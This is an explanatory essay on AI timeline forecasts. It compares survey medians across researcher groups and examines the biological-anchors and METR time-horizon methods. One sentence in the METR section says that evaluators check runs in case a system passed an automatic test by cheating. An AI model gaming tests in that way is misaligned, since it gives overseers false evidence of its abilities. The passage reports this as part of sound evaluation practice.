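# Why researchers who study machine cognition expect transformative AI soon, and how much their estimates are worth

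## What a timeline is and what is claimed about people with short ones

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or of effect on the world. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and policy analysts make these forecasts, with dates ranging from next year to the next century. The differences matter in practice because a government that expects machines to do most office work by 2030 has to prepare for different things, and in a different order, than one that expects this in 2070.

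People who argue about these dates often end up arguing about the forecasters. Many claim that researchers who study both current AI systems and what a general, possibly dangerous, machine mind would need expect powerful AI sooner than other AI researchers or the public do. They also claim that these researchers' greater familiarity with the problem is a reason to believe them. To test these claims, we need to know what event a date refers to and what a forecaster means by giving it.

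### The event behind the date

The broadest milestone in common use is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a great deal to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which AI could pass in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that causes such a transition. It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of world wages. Or it could itself be the main cause of the transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons. AI could therefore meet the definition without having a humanlike mind, or even a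 very broad one.

Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Many underestimated the size of the change, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than they did during the Black Death or either world war.

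Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. The term refers to a system's abilities rather than its effects on the world, and its exact definition varies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of most economically valuable work. Another approach uses test batteries from psychology to score each system across ten domains of human cognition, on which GPT-4 reached 27 per cent and GPT-5 reached 57 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition, under which AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms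 a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in it, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

On a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that the leading systems at the time should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar a bit higher but agrees that this is debatable. He compares the concept to a cloud on a mountainside, which is a useful landmark from the valley but much less useful to hikers already in the mist. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers the term "human-level AI" for a related reason: it is openly vague, which prompts people to ask "human-level at what?"

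*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines two milestones used in surveys of AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. Full automation of labour arrives when the same holds for every occupation. Respondents were told to consider whether each was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Their median dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, although the two events seem nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and cannot fully explain it. Sarma and colleagues still give an older definition of HLMI, a system that equals or beats the typical worker in most professions. That standard is easier to meet, so older HLMI dates are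 not directly comparable with recent ones.

Superintelligence is a more distant milestone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Karnofsky quotes, defines it as an intellect far beyond human cognitive performance in practically every domain that matters. The superhuman AI researcher is a narrower milestone than any of these. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it at roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Such a system might be poor at law or nursing. Forecasters single it out because it could work on its own successors, and many expect the broader milestones to follow quickly.

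A capability can also exist for some time before it changes anything. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a system's first appearance (probably inside the company that built it), its wide deployment, and measurable change in society. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other events that people give dates for, including the point after which human decisions can no longer alter the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and human extinction.

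Two people can therefore name different years while expecting the same course of events. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might appear by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord cites them as the short and long ends of the debate. They do disagree, but by less than the eighteen or so years between their dates, because Amodei was dating a capability, whereas full automation of remote work could, on one reading, wait for employers to reorganise around the machines. A single forecaster also gives different dates for different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in April 2025 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *Q3.5* update,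 had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI.

### Median, mode and tail

Even when the event is fixed, a single year is a poor summary of a forecast, because a full timeline is a probability distribution over when the event will happen. F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by date t. The median is the date at which F(t) reaches one half, when the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mode is the single most likely year. The tail is the probability left over for distant dates, 1 − F(t) when t is far off, including the chance that the event never happens.

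In AI forecasts, the mode is usually earlier than the median because the curve is lopsided. The event can't happen in the past, but it could easily happen decades later than expected. Suppose a forecaster thinks next year is slightly more likely than any other single year, but spreads most of the probability over the following forty. The mode is next year, but the median is many years later.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case of readers confusing a forecast's mode with its median. Published in April 2025, it is a detailed scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds superhuman AI within a few years. Many readers took the title to be the authors' median, the year by which they thought this would probably have happened. In a note added to the foreword in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 was their mode, the single most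 likely year, at the time of publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". For AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the median was then 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, and 2031 for Lifland.

The scenario uses 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. His median moved to 2028 shortly before publication, but the team kept the original date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that nearly everyone on the team still regarded 2027 as the most likely year or close to it.

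Several newspapers later reported that the authors had pushed their date back, measuring the delay from 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, correctly objected that this compared an old mode with the output of a new model run on median assumptions. Four years of Lifland's apparent delay were already in his estimate when the scenario was published. The authors have since changed their dates, though, first to later years and then, in November 2026, to earlier ones.

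Ord's essay for Forethought examines Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026. The curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80 per cent of the probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. By American presidential term, the forecast put 28 per cent on the current term, 35 on the next, 13 on the one after that and 24 on everything later. Someone who hears only "2030" will probably imagine a year or two either side. Ord suggests that a sensible official who saw the whole curve would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this conclusion undersells the forecast but is nearer the truth than "four years".

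Some medians are also conditional. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. That implies only a 40 per cent chance by 2050, so without the condition the median year would be some way after 2050.

The meaning of "short" has also changed. Toner recalls that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines argued that very advanced AI might come within ten or twenty years, while their opponents saw no sign of it in the next thirty. In 2016 Karnofsky defended at length a probability of just 10 per cent for transformative AI within twenty years. Erdil's estimate of 2045 would have sounded bold then but now counts as long. To keep the meaning fixed, we can call a timeline short if its median falls within ten years of the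 day the forecaster states it. By that rule, Kokotajlo and Lifland had short timelines in April 2025. Ord's 2026 timeline was not short, because its median was 2038, although it gave substantial probability to the next few years.

### The people under comparison

General AI researchers are the easiest group to define. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Someone who improves medical image analysis counts as much as someone trying to build a general agent. Grace and colleagues note that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

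AGI-focused researchers try to build general AI, or study what a general and possibly dangerous machine mind would require. There is no membership list and no agreed way to sample them. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, are clear examples. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, and Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of machines smarter than people. The group overlaps with the general researchers, since many of its members publish at the same conferences.

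Superforecasters are people the company Good Judgment has selected for their accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most qualified through top results in an earlier forecasting tournament, and the rest through high accuracy on the company's public platform. Their advantage in accuracy has lasted over several years of geopolitical questions. Those questions resolve soon and often, and it is not obvious that skill at them carries over to a technology with no precedent.

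Company leaders know about systems that outsiders have not seen, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade. By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In these comparisons, "the public" means survey respondents with no special knowledge of AI. The term "experts" can mislead, because the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel mixes AI scientists with industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so it matches neither of the two research groups.

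### Two claims in one

The claim that researchers who study machine cognition expect transformative AI soon has no standard statement, and people tend to assume it in passing. Kaj Sotala came close to describing it in *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines?*, a question posted in December 2024 on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk. Sotala had noticed many people there who expected AGI within about five years and often defended the date by saying that they had thought about it a lot, or that people at OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to believe it. Sotala added that most machine-learning researchers did not appear to agree.

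That complaint contains two claims. The first is that people who study both current AI and the requirements of a general mind predict earlier dates than other people do. Surveys can test this if researchers ask each group about the same event at about the same time and compare the median answers. The second is that these people's dates deserve extra weight. No survey of opinion can establish that, however large the gap it finds, because either group could still be wrong.

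The descriptive claim could therefore be true even if the evidential one is false. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that people who engage with questions about advanced AI may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology. If so, those who study it most closely would give early dates whether or not their studies had taught them anything about timing. It is also unclear whose knowledge is relevant. A commenter on Toner's essay described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them. One answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter suggested that either the physicists did not know the latest AI, or the people who know the latest AI do not know physics and underestimate the work.

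There are four views about what short timelines are worth, and a person can hold more than one of them. The first is that short estimates reflect knowledge, because people who understand both today's systems and what general intelligence requires can see how little separates them. The second is that the estimates reflect selection and shared opinion, because the field attracts people who already expect AI soon, and they then adopt one another's estimates. The third is that important ideas are still missing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that original thinking about the nature of intelligence is a necessary input and is growing far more slowly than computing power. The fourth is that nobody can know the date. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It,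 Everyone Dies*, makes a comparison with the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not say when the first would be ready.

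## What surveys show about who predicts early dates

Existing surveys allow only a rough comparison between AGI-focused researchers and other groups. One old dataset separates AGI researchers from other AI researchers but contains very few people. The large surveys treat AI researchers as one population. The best recent figures for people who work on AI safety come from a small survey with its own definition of AGI.

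### Public predictions up to 2015

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected many public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, sorted the people who made them into four groups. For predictions made since 2000, its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates of 2033 for people working on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else.

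The median AGI researcher therefore predicted a date 18 years earlier than the median AI researcher. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups, and at least 60 years between the least optimistic. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, added that about 85 per cent of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. The groups were too small for this to be decisive. The 85 per cent represents 11 of the 13 AGI researchers, and the other groups consisted of 16 AI researchers, six futurists and six others.

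Grace calls the sorting quick and imprecise. A colleague assigned people to groups using his knowledge of the field and some online searching. He did not think he had looked at the predicted dates beforehand, but he probably knew some of them already. If he was more likely to call someone an AGI researcher when he remembered that person as an optimist, the sorting created part of the gap. Grace raises a similar worry about the futurists, since he may have chosen that label based on how confidently people spoke about future technology.

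The dates are also partly interpretation. Most people had not stated a probability, so the team recorded the first year by which each person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. People also made these predictions over a period of at least twelve years, so the same date can represent different timelines. Someone who named 2033 in 2001 thought human-level AI was 32 years away, while someone who named it in 2012 thought it was 21 years away. Neither would have had a short timeline by the ten-year rule. At most, these data show that AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than their colleagues did, which does not mean they expected it soon.

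Grace points out that people who volunteer predictions in public also tend to give earlier dates than people whom researchers approach more or less at random. The medians for all four groups are therefore probably too early. Surveys from the same period do not have this problem. AI Impacts mentions one by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in which computer scientists and other academics held similar views. Four groups of experts who answered a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 gave a 50% chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. That questionnaire used the older definition of HLMI, which is easier to meet.

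### AI researchers in general

Most of what we know about the views of AI researchers in general comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends consulting this wider group to reduce the selection effects of asking only people who work on AGI directly.

The sampling is more careful than in most surveys of the field. For the 2023 round, the team found email addresses for 20,066 researchers who had published at the six chosen venues (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The team wrote to them individually, offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" (Grace, *FAQ*). About 15 per cent took part, which is normal for a mailing of that size, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end.

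In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. The 2022 round, with 738 respondents, put the date at 2060. In the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it dropped to 2047. The 2023 round drew on six venues, up from two in the earlier rounds, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against adding a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues to the series, because that survey reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI.

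That jump makes it risky to compare groups surveyed in different years. Similar researchers answered an identical question, and their median moved 13 years in little more than a year, which is most of the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the 2015 data. A difference between one group's answers from 2023 and another group's from 2026 may be due to news from the years between.

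Grace and colleagues report that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those from other regions. They were 84 per cent as likely as the average researcher to take part, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Since researchers who studied on different continents can differ by a decade, a gap of that size between AGI researchers and their colleagues need not reflect a difference in knowledge.

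Only 10.3 per cent of the researchers surveyed by Grace's team said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that just 21 per cent of the AI experts surveyed knew a core concept of AI safety, and that those who knew such concepts tended to be more worried about AI. This does not show whether the same people expect transformative AI earlier, but it does suggest that AGI-focused researchers and general AI researchers differ in what they have read and thought about, even when they publish at the same conferences.

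In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. This is consistent with a cautious field, but it doesn't establish when respondents expect AGI. A researcher could doubt that larger models will be enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea within five years.

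When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the evidence in April 2026, the most recent large survey of researchers they could cite was still the 2023 round. Its estimate was 2047, while prediction markets, and models that project from trends in computing power, had central estimates in the 2030s.

### How much the wording matters

The 2047 date for HLMI comes from 1,714 researchers who answered a question about tasks, and the 2116 date for full automation of labour comes from another 774 who answered one about occupations. The team assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups cannot explain the 69-year gap. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

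Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. One is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This seems unlikely to explain much, because respondents would have to expect a disruption lasting decades. The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before dating full automation, respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Considering hard cases one by one may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or estimated when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions.

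A smaller change in format also has a large effect. Half the respondents were given years and estimated the probability that HLMI would exist by each. The other half were given probabilities and estimated the years. Counting from 2023, the combined forecast reached 50 per cent after 34 years (2057) in the first format and after 17 years (2040) in the second.

The raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) show the inconsistency clearly. Respondents asked when HLMI would be 50 per cent likely gave a median of 20 years, but those asked how likely it would be in 20 years gave a median of 30 per cent.

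The published date also depends on how the team combines the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, F_i(t), to each person's three points and then average the curves across all N respondents:

F(t) = (1/N) × [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_N(t)]

The headline date is when this average reaches 50 per cent. Adamczewski instead took the median of the individual curves at each date and merged the questions about tasks and occupations. This gave a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. He had very low confidence that the median was the better way to combine answers, and moderate confidence that merging the questions was an improvement. The 2073 date is a compromise between two conflicting sets of answers, and Adamczewski advises against reporting any single year.

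He is much surer that summaries should show how widely researchers disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1 to 60 per cent. On the question about occupations, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed one cluster near zero and another near certainty, so a date in the middle matches almost nobody's view. The researchers may not realise how divided they are. When Grace and colleagues asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10 per cent said "a lot".

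These effects are about as large as the differences between groups, or larger. Changing the question format shifted the same population's estimate by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks shifted it by 69. AGI researchers and other AI researchers differed by 18 years in the 2015 data. Many respondents probably formed a rough impression on the spot, shaped partly by the question. Grace accepts that the dates are not very reliable, but argues that policy has to rest on some guess about the future and that informed guesses are better than unstated ones. They can also correct false impressions. Even this cautious population, in aggregate, gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027.

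### Safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and work on other threats to human survival, asked attendees for their forecasts. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. The organisers defined AGI as a system that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy, and told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

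The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance by 2033. The middle half of these dates ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045. Nearly three quarters of respondents gave a date of 2035 or earlier, so most had short timelines by the ten-year rule. Several said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out manual work, and one put the difference at one to three years.

The safety leaders probably do expect AGI earlier than general AI researchers, but we can't tell from these surveys by how much. The safety leaders' median is 14 years earlier than the general researchers' 2023 median for HLMI and 83 years earlier than their median for full automation of labour. The summit's wording refers to roles and jobs, which makes it closer to the question about full automation, but it leaves out the last tenth of roles, which may be the hardest to automate. The two surveys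 are also more than two years apart. General researchers would have had to move their HLMI median 14 years earlier in that time to match the safety leaders. That is a big shift, but they had made one almost as big between 2022 and 2023.

The answers come only from attendees whom the organisers regarded as leaders in the field and who agreed to publication. Other people who study the dangers of AGI may have different views, and someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to attend such a meeting.

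### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids some of these problems because the Forecasting Research Institute asks several groups the same questions in the same weeks. In the round from 20 April to 11 May 2026, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' median of 2050. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Without that assumption, their chance by 2065 drops to about 60 per cent, so their median would fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

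That is about two decades or more after the safety leaders' 2033. The two surveys were only a couple of months apart, so news between them cannot explain much of the gap. Different definitions might explain some of it. The panel's strict standard applies to every mainly non-physical occupation, while the summit's definition of AGI requires only nine in ten roles but includes manual ones.

The panel's question also differs in form, because panellists predict when most of them will agree that AGI exists. Agreement might come years after the technology. The same distinction led to a correction of an earlier result, recorded in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute had presented the result as the probability of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would choose that scenario as the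 closest match to events.

Superforecasters and experts now give similar estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. The institute asked them to rate this on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' average was 8.06 and the superforecasters' was 7.89, up from 7.86 and 7.50 nine months earlier, so the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much. The public's average barely changed over the same period, from 7.18 to 7.25.

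The institute's results include forecasts of when an AI will succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The results include no AGI date for the public, but these forecasts for a narrower milestone are the clearest evidence that the public expects slower progress than people who follow AI closely.

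The public's answers do not fit together very well, however. At the start of the survey, the longest such task took a human expert 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. Together, the public's two medians imply that the figure would double in about eight months and then take a decade to rise from 3 hours to 8. It seems more likely that many people extended a recent trend to answer one question and relied on a general sense of "far off" for the other than that they expected progress to stall in this way.

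Some groups outside AI research also expect AGI early. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) covers a survey taken between November 2024 and January 2025 by 421 people who chose to make predictions about AI. Their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after.

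The security professionals surveyed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* are not typical of their field. Of those surveyed, 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some capacity, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, backed the survey. Still, they include officials, officers and policy specialists as well as technical experts, and their answers are closer to those of the safety leaders than to those of researchers who publish at AI conferences.

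### Where the pattern holds

The main dates appear together below. The milestones differ, so the gap between two rows is only partly a gap between two groups.

| Year of forecast | Group | Sample | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2000 (compared in 2015) | AGI researchers | 13 | Human-level AI more likely than not | 2033 |
| Since 2000 (compared in 2015) | Other AI researchers | 16 | Same | 2051 |
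| Since 2000 (compared in 2015) | Futurists | 6 | Same | 2031 |
| Since 2000 (compared in 2015) | Others | 6 | Same | 2101 |
| 2012–13 | Experts | Four groups | HLMI, older and easier definition | 2040–2050 |
| 2022 | Authors at two AI conferences | 738 in whole survey | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2022 | Authors at two AI conferences | 738 in whole survey | Full automation of labour | 2164 |
| 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 1,714 | HLMI | 2047 |
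| 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 774 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| 2024–25 | People who entered an AI forecasting survey | 421 | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| February 2026 | AI safety and existential risk leaders | 59 | AI able to automate over 90% of 2025 job roles | 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | At least 264, including superforecasters | Most panellists agree AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
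| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | Included in the 264 | Same | 2047 |

The evidence for the descriptive claim is strongest for the safety leaders. Their median date is earlier than that of any broad group of researchers or experts, and the gap of at least 17 years between them and the expert panel is hard to explain by differences in definitions alone. The 2015 data also support the claim, although 11 people out of 13 would be weak evidence on their own.

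More expert groups do not consistently give earlier dates. Superforecasters, whose skill is in forecasting, gave slightly earlier dates than the panel's experts for both AGI and the eight-hour software task. Futurists matched the AGI researchers in 2015, and the volunteers in the 2024–25 forecasting survey gave an earlier date than the safety leaders did a year later. People can evidently arrive at early dates without doing research on machine minds. The groups with early dates more obviously share a strong interest in advanced AI, which could come from knowledge or from a prior belief that AI will arrive soon.

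Comparing respondents within a single survey would distinguish these possibilities better than comparing different surveys. The tenth of Grace's respondents who are particularly interested in smarter-than-human machines publish at the same venues as the rest and answered the same questions in the same weeks. If their dates were no earlier than their colleagues', the claim would apply to a community of safety specialists and some builders of AGI, but not to AI researchers who have only thought harder about what such machines would do.

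## How researchers arrive at a date

Whether an early date reflects knowledge depends partly on how the forecaster reached it. Some forecasters estimate how much computation a human-level system would need and when somebody could afford it. Others measure what AI systems can do now and extend the trend. The most detailed forecasts add a simulation of AI research in which AI does a growing share of the work, speeding up its own development. All these methods combine measurements with guesses, and changing one guess can move the date by years.

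### Computation and the brain

The best-known forecast based on computation is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra counted computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, took about 10²³ of them. She wanted to know how many FLOPs it would take to train transformative AI, and when a developer would be able and willing to pay for them.

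According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra first estimated how much computation a human brain performs. She then estimated how much it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a neural network that does as much computation as a brain when it runs. This depends on how far ahead the system must learn to plan, so she made separate estimates for short and long periods. She also included some quite different anchors, such as all the computation that animal brains have performed over evolutionary history, since that process produced human intelligence. She weighted the anchors by plausibility and combined them.

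The next step was to project how quickly developers would close the gap. They can spend more money, buy cheaper chips, or find better algorithms that need less computation for the same result. Multiplying these effects together gives the growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently developers can use it. If the growth rate is constant, the waiting time is:

years = log(compute required ÷ effective compute available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

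Cotra's median was in the early 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extended version in which AI speeds up its own development, and this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Both dates now look late to most people who make such forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces the problem mainly to the forecast for effective compute. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI, it grew 10.7-fold, because developers had 3.6 times as much computing power each year and used it 3.0 times as efficiently. The forecasts for spending and chip prices were close, although they didn't account for companies also running their training for longer. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but they improved by about 200 per cent. On a logarithmic scale,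 this error accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall.

Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mostly on a single study. Hernandez and Brown compared image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and found that the newest needed 44 times less computation to match the oldest, a halving every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise a system that nobody has built. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this and that others might reasonably adjust the figure differently. Later work found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and the image-recognition task was easy. The study's figure would have been much too low even without Cotra's adjustment.

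Under the formula, the growth rate mattered more than the strange anchors did. The retrospective puts the gap that AI has to cross at about a factor of a trillion, which would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. If the required computation is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only one or two years. Removing every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the result.

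Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's growth rates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds that GATE, Epoch's own model with a similar brain-based requirement, gives 2034. These corrections improve the figures for growth in computing power and efficiency, which people can measure, but they don't show whether the anchors were right. The retrospective could only compare Cotra's date with later forecasts, and nobody has yet found out how much computation is enough.

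Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had objected to the whole method in 2021. In the retrospective's account, he saw no reason to trust the anchors. He also expected a new approach to AI whose effect nobody could express as a steady improvement in efficiency. Engineers could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900, and the difference wasn't more of the same resources. Yudkowsky nevertheless expected AI before the 2050s, arguing that if existing methods would take that long, researchers would probably find better ones first.

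The retrospective finds no such break as of 2026, since computing power and efficiency had continued to predict progress fairly well. It gives Yudkowsky more credit for arguing that AI would come earlier than Cotra's date, either because existing methods worked quickly or because new ones replaced them. Part of his objection to the anchors still holds, because even perfect data on computing power can't give a date without an assumption about how much computing power intelligence requires.

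Two others criticised how the calculation handled uncertainty. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers, and that many of Cotra's were rough guesses. He suspected that her result depended mainly on Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, but he also mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noted that Cotra had entered important growth rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the result look more certain than it was. Her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance of dates as early as the current median.

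### The length of task an AI can complete

Many recent forecasts start from what AI systems can do instead of from the brain. The most popular measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff give each system more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also pay skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations as each task's human time. Each system attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs in case the system passed the automatic test by cheating.

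AI systems usually succeed at tasks that take a person a few minutes and fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each system's results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human expert needs. The fitted number a reflects the system's general ability, and b reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks lengthen. The 50 per cent time horizon is the value of t at which P is one half, where log₂ t = a ÷ b. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which P is 0.8.

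A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish a task several times faster. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

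To turn this measurement into a date, forecasters assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate:

time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

The Forecasting Research Institute's baseline from April 2026 is an 80 per cent horizon of 1.5 hours. If the milestone requires a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of 1,333, which is about 10.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take about 41 months, until late 2029. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 73 months, until spring 2032. Raising the requirement to three work-years would add 1.6 doublings, or between six months and a year.

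| Required horizon at 80% success | Doublings from 1.5 hours | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 6.8 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 10.4 | October 2029 | May 2032 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 12.0 | April 2030 | April 2033 |
| One hundred work-years (200,000 hours) | 17.0 | December 2031 | March 2036 |

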